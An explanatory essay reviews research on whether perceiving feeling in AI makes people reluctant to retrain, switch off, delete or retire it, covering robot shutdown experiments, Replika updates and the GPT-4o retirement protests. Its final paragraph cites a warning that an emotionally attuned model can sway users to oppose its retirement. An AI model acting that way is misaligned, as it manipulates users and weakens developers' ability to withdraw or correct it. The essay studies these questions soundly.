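Besides restricting what an AI system may do, a developer can retrain it, switch it off or delete it. Retraining changes a system's behaviour, usually by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Switching a system off stops it temporarily but leaves it intact. Deleting every copy erases it permanently. People who perceive feeling in an AI may object to some of these acts more than others, because they could see switching off as sleep, deletion as death, and retraining as anything from education to brainwashing.

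A few laboratory experiments cover switching off a robot, and a few studies cover destroying one or throwing it away. No published experiment seems to test whether people who see feeling in an AI are less willing to retrain, reset or edit it. The nearest evidence comes from research on punishment and from users whose companion chatbots were changed by the developers.

### Punishing a machine and expecting it to learn

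Many people want to punish a machine that has done harm, even though they expect punishment to achieve little. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, 3,315 US residents each read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, working either under supervision or completely autonomously. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated how much the machines deserved punishment at 1.42 on average, and the humans at 2.41. They thought the machines were hardly aware of what they were doing, rating their awareness at 0.54 on average, compared with 1.92 for the humans.

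Participants who had read about a machine also used a scale from −2 to 2 to rate what punishing it would achieve. The table shows the average ratings and how strongly they correlated with the wish to punish.

| Purpose of punishment | Mean rating (−2 to 2) | Correlation with wish to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution (giving the machine what it deserves) | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| Deterrence (discouraging future offences) | −0.75 | 0.34 |
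| Reform (the machine learns from what it did wrong) | 0.55 | −0.02 |

Reform is the closest of these purposes to retraining, because both aim to change how the machine behaves. It was also the only purpose that participants, on average, thought punishment would serve. The study's correlations cast doubt on the researchers' suggestion that reform may be crucial to people's desire to punish machines, since participants who thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing were no keener to punish it than those who did not. People who think an AI can improve may want an engineer to fix it instead, but the survey did not offer that option. The researchers call for studies of how people imagine reprogramming.

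The results also provide little evidence about perceived feeling, because being aware of one's actions is closer to agency than to experience. If participants rejected retribution because they thought a machine cannot suffer, they might be more likely to support punishing an AI that seemed able to feel pain.

### Changing a system that seems to feel

Perceived feeling could also make people either more or less willing to retrain an AI. Caviola warns that people who see an AI as sentient might oppose safety measures such as aligning its values strictly with human ones, because this could look like "brainwashing". Caviola adds that if an AI really were sentient, altering its personality, preferences or memories without consent could violate its autonomy.

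But retraining can also be the gentler choice. The owner of a dog that has bitten someone may pay for training because the alternative is to put the dog down. Someone who thinks an AI can feel might likewise prefer retraining it to deleting it, but prefer leaving it unchanged to either. An experiment would therefore have to specify the alternative to retraining. Perceived feeling should lower support for retraining when the other option is to leave the AI alone, and raise it when the other option is to delete the AI.

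The closest real cases involve Replika, an app that gives each user a companion chatbot. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. When the developer removed erotic roleplay in an update, companions that had previously joined in began answering "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) proposes that such changes distress users because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual.

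Earlier updates had caused similar distress. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes users who found that their companions spoke differently, had lost memories and seemed emotionally unavailable. They called their reaction "post-update blues". Some felt an update had left the companion "lobotomized", and some grieved as if they had lost a close friend.

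"Lobotomized" describes damage to a mind, so these reactions seem to support Caviola's concern about how people would see retraining. But many users then tried to repair the change by voting the chatbot's replies up or down, or by repeating conversations, until it behaved more as it had before. Replika also sells options for customising a companion's personality and traits. Users who shape a companion in these ways can hardly object to every change in its personality. Their grief may instead come from losing the particular companion they knew and having no say in it, which would hurt whether or not they thought the update had harmed the companion.

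### Switching off a robot that pleads

Experiments on switching off robots are useful because they record what people do. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and it either asked politely to make one or insisted that it was its turn.

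Participants were told that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot began pleading to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, but they took different amounts of time.

| Mean seconds until the robot was off | Insistent robot | Polite robot |
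|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

Participants took nearly three times as long with the polite, helpful robot as with the insistent, unhelpful one. Helpfulness and politeness each had a statistically significant effect. But the groups were very small. Only eight people met the polite, helpful robot, and their times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 15 to 54 seconds.

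Bartneck and colleagues treated hesitation as a sign that people saw the robot as alive, but they did not ask participants whether it could feel. Participants may have hesitated out of gratitude to a good partner, a possibility the researchers themselves raise, citing the rule that one good turn deserves another. The robot also began pleading as soon as timing began, so part of the delay may have been time spent listening.

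In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) varied whether a robot objected to being switched off. The 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. One version of the robot joked, shared its own likes and said it was looking forward to its birthday. The other just recorded the answers. An experimenter in another room selected the robot's lines from a script.

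A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, the robot said "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared it would not get light again. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42.

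The table shows how long the others waited before they first tried to switch the robot off. Horstmann and colleagues started timing after the robot had finished speaking, so these figures do not include time spent listening to it.

| Mean seconds before the first attempt | No objection | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused robot | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Sociable robot | 5.1 | 6.2 |

### Feeling, surprise or obedience

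When both robots objected to being switched off, people took much longer to switch off the task-focused robot than the sociable one, which had talked about its pleasures and dislikes for ten minutes. If people hesitate because they see feeling in a robot, the sociable robot should have caused the longer delay. Horstmann and colleagues attribute the result to surprise, because an emotional outburst from a machine that has only recorded answers is puzzling and people need time to make sense of it. Times in the slower group varied widely, so a few very slow participants may also have raised its average.

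Surprise is a weaker explanation for leaving the robot on. Of the 14 people who did so, eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they did not want to act against its will, and only one mentioned surprise, with some giving more than one reason. Pity implies that they saw some feeling in the robot, or reacted as if they did, while respect for its will has more to do with agency. This fits the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, in which the wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both perceived feeling and perceived agency. The robot's plea expressed both fear and a wish, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

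The sociable style did not significantly affect how many people left the robot on, although 14 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the choice but did not hesitate longer before making it.

Obedience probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Everyone in the 2007 study switched off a robot that pleaded, compared with 70% in the 2018 study. If the true refusal rate in 2007 had been above about 9%, at least one of the 38 participants would probably have refused. They had read in advance that they would have to switch the robot off and were then directly told to do it, whereas the 2018 participants were offered the option of switching Nao off. According to the 2007 paper, nobody forced the participants and they could have given in to the robot, although Popular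 Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* states that a scientist forced them.

Even that offer may have put pressure on people. They rated it 2.92 on average on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), so some who switched Nao off may have thought the experimenter wanted them to. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter urged people to give a learner electric shocks. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that repeated this with a robot as the learner. All participants gave the robot the maximum shock, although they showed compassion for it. So someone who obeys an order to shut down an AI may still believe, or half believe, that the AI can suffer.

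People objected more to pausing a robot in one experiment than to erasing one in the other, but the difference in instructions explains this better than the permanence of the shutdown, which neither experiment varied. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate in particular when a robot would lose its memory or personality. That is plausible, but every participant in the 2007 study had read that this would happen, so there was no comparison group. Nao's users had heard nothing about lost memories, but the robot's stated fear of permanent darkness could have made a pause sound like death.

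People may also judge a shutdown partly by whether it looks like a death, even when they don't know what happens to the machine's memory. In an experiment with a robotic arm, when the motors cut out suddenly, most participants reacted as if the robot had died. When the arm folded slowly inward, most said it had gone to sleep.

In surveys, the term "shut down" also leaves unclear whether the AI is stopped temporarily or permanently. In a poll of 65 university students, 27% agreed that it is immoral to shut down a non-hostile conscious AI and about half disagreed, while 46% agreed that it is immoral to make a conscious AI work against its will. Students who pictured a temporary shutdown may have seen little wrong with it. The sample is too small and narrow to show much about the wider public, but it suggests that people who would protect a conscious AI from forced labour may still accept switching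 it off.

### Destroying a robot or throwing it away

The most direct evidence that perceived feeling protects a machine comes from dilemmas in which people could sacrifice a robot to save anonymous humans. Sari Nijssen and colleagues found that participants were less likely to sacrifice the robot when the text presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions, according to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary from Radboud University.

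Because the researchers varied the description, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between ratings. It agrees with the Corion experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, where describing an AI as sentient usually raised moral consideration for it. But the description mentioned thoughts as well as pain and emotions, so greater perceived agency may have contributed. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* emphasises the capacity to feel when it cites the result. People may also weigh a robot's life differently when no human life is at stake, as when a company deletes an old model to save money.

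How people treat a machine can also affect how much feeling they see in it. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's household robot, HK-12, had broken down. In one version, participants imagined worrying about HK-12 and repairing it with a screwdriver. In another, they imagined only moving it to the next room. In two further versions, they imagined watching the relative do the same things.

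Readers who imagined repairing HK-12 thought it more capable of feeling pleasure, and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked, than readers who imagined moving it. Neither difference appeared when readers imagined watching a relative do the repair. Among readers who imagined acting themselves, the estimated indirect effect of repair on reluctance, through perceived capacity for pleasure, was between about 0.1 and 0.9 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval) in a mediation analysis.

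Tanibe and colleagues explain this with the pairing of moral agent and moral patient: a person who has done the robot a kindness sees it as having benefited, and so as able to enjoy things. Readers were no keener to keep the robot when the relative repaired it, which counts against the explanation that people want to keep a repaired robot because it is more useful. The mediation analysis cannot rule out attachment, a more serious rival explanation. People may grow fond of something they have looked after, and fondness could make them both believe it feels pleasure and want to keep it.

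Imagined help is also limited as evidence about real users, because most participants were young acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants, and they read only a few sentences about HK-12. Seeing an AI's work may affect the moral standing people give the AI less than caring for the AI does. Lima and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings and found no significant effect on the moral standing they gave the system that made them.

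Harming a robot can have a similar effect to helping it. Tanibe and colleagues cite experiments by Ward, Olsen and Wegner in which people credited a robot with more capacity for pain after reading that someone had harmed it. A plan to destroy an AI might therefore lead some people to see feeling in it that they had not seen before. If researchers measure perceived feeling only after a company announces a deletion, they could mistake this reaction for the reason people object.

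### Sparing a chatbot without believing that it suffers

People may also hold back from harming an AI they do not think can feel. In an experiment in *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 US participants played three rounds of a game with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In each round they could harm the model for a small bonus. It vividly simulated suffering if they did and thanked them if they refrained. Participants were generally sceptical that AI can suffer, yet on average they chose harm in only 1.4 of the three rounds, giving up slightly more than half of the bonuses.

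Participants became less willing to harm the model in later rounds. They may have begun to wonder whether it felt something, or they may simply have disliked reading the simulated suffering and enjoyed being thanked. The bonus was small, so avoiding unpleasant text could have been worth more to them than the money. A version in which the model responded neutrally would show how much of their restraint depended on its display of distress.

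Participants who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the model. In Tanibe and colleagues' experiment, people with stronger psychopathic tendencies thought HK-12 was less capable of feeling pleasure. Differences in general callousness could therefore make perceived feeling correlate with gentle treatment, even if neither causes the other.

The game did not involve shutting the model down, and three rounds gave people little time to get to know it. But the results still weaken the common inference that someone who refuses to hurt or switch off an AI must think it has feelings.

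### The retirement of GPT-4o

The same caution applies to protests by people who had used GPT-4o for months. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The campaign was still going in October, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). At that time, OpenAI was about to stop offering the earliest version of GPT-4o to developers too, though they could still use other versions.

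Some protesters wrote about GPT-4o as if it were a person. The title of *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) comes from one user's plea, and others wrote of the model's "soul". A user whose companion was called Rui explained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These users saw an individual character in GPT-4o that its replacement did not have.

This is evidence that users were attached to the model, but weaker evidence that they thought it could suffer. People say that a broadcaster killed a television series without believing that the series has feelings. "Feels human" may describe the user's experience of talking to the model. The comparison to losing a friend is about the user's grief, and someone can grieve for Rui without believing that Rui was afraid.

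*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments after the August switch, some expressing grief and others making ordinary product complaints. One Japanese commenter had cried all morning over the lost bond, while an English-language commenter found the new version worse at reasoning and wanted the old one back as an option. People can therefore sign the same petition because they are grieving, because they think the new version performs worse, or because they want to choose between versions.

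| Objection to retiring a model | Belief about feeling it requires | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The model would suffer or die | The model can feel | Preserving it, even if nobody can use it |
| The user would lose a companion | None | Continued access to the same model |
| The replacement works less well | None | A better replacement, or a choice of models |

The campaigners' demands help distinguish these objections. On 7 October 2026 a long-standing supporter, posting as BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI should release the weights of GPT-4o under a suitable licence. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the request to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI would then not have to keep running the model itself.

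The proposal separates ending a service from losing the model for good. It does not show concern for GPT-4o's feelings, though, because releasing the weights would let anyone with suitable computers use the model again. BlueBeba's stated arguments also concern the model's value to people. One is that OpenAI calls the model too outdated to keep but considers it too valuable to release. Another is that it understands people in real time, including their jokes and tone of voice. A demand that OpenAI store the weights safely without giving anyone access would be better evidence that campaigners cared about the model for its own sake.

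The largest count of posts, in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), points to similar concerns. Of the posts that the researchers could classify, 14.9% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o and 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Together these 17,335 posts formed the largest thematic group. A further 10.9% organised collective action. The counts do not show how many protesters attributed feelings to the model, because a user can write about any of these subjects without doing so.

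*Empathy Is Not What Changed* draws on research about attachment to interpret the protests as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That division seems too sharp, since a user can miss a companion and also be right that its replacement does some tasks worse. The pattern recurred when OpenAI set a retirement date for a newer model, GPT-5.6, in November 2026. Users called the decision painful and complained that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

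Attachment could still make a faulty system harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement. Users could be influenced in this way without believing that the model has feelings. If a company needed to withdraw a dangerous chatbot quickly and told users that the chatbot feels nothing, many of them would still have a reason to oppose the withdrawal.
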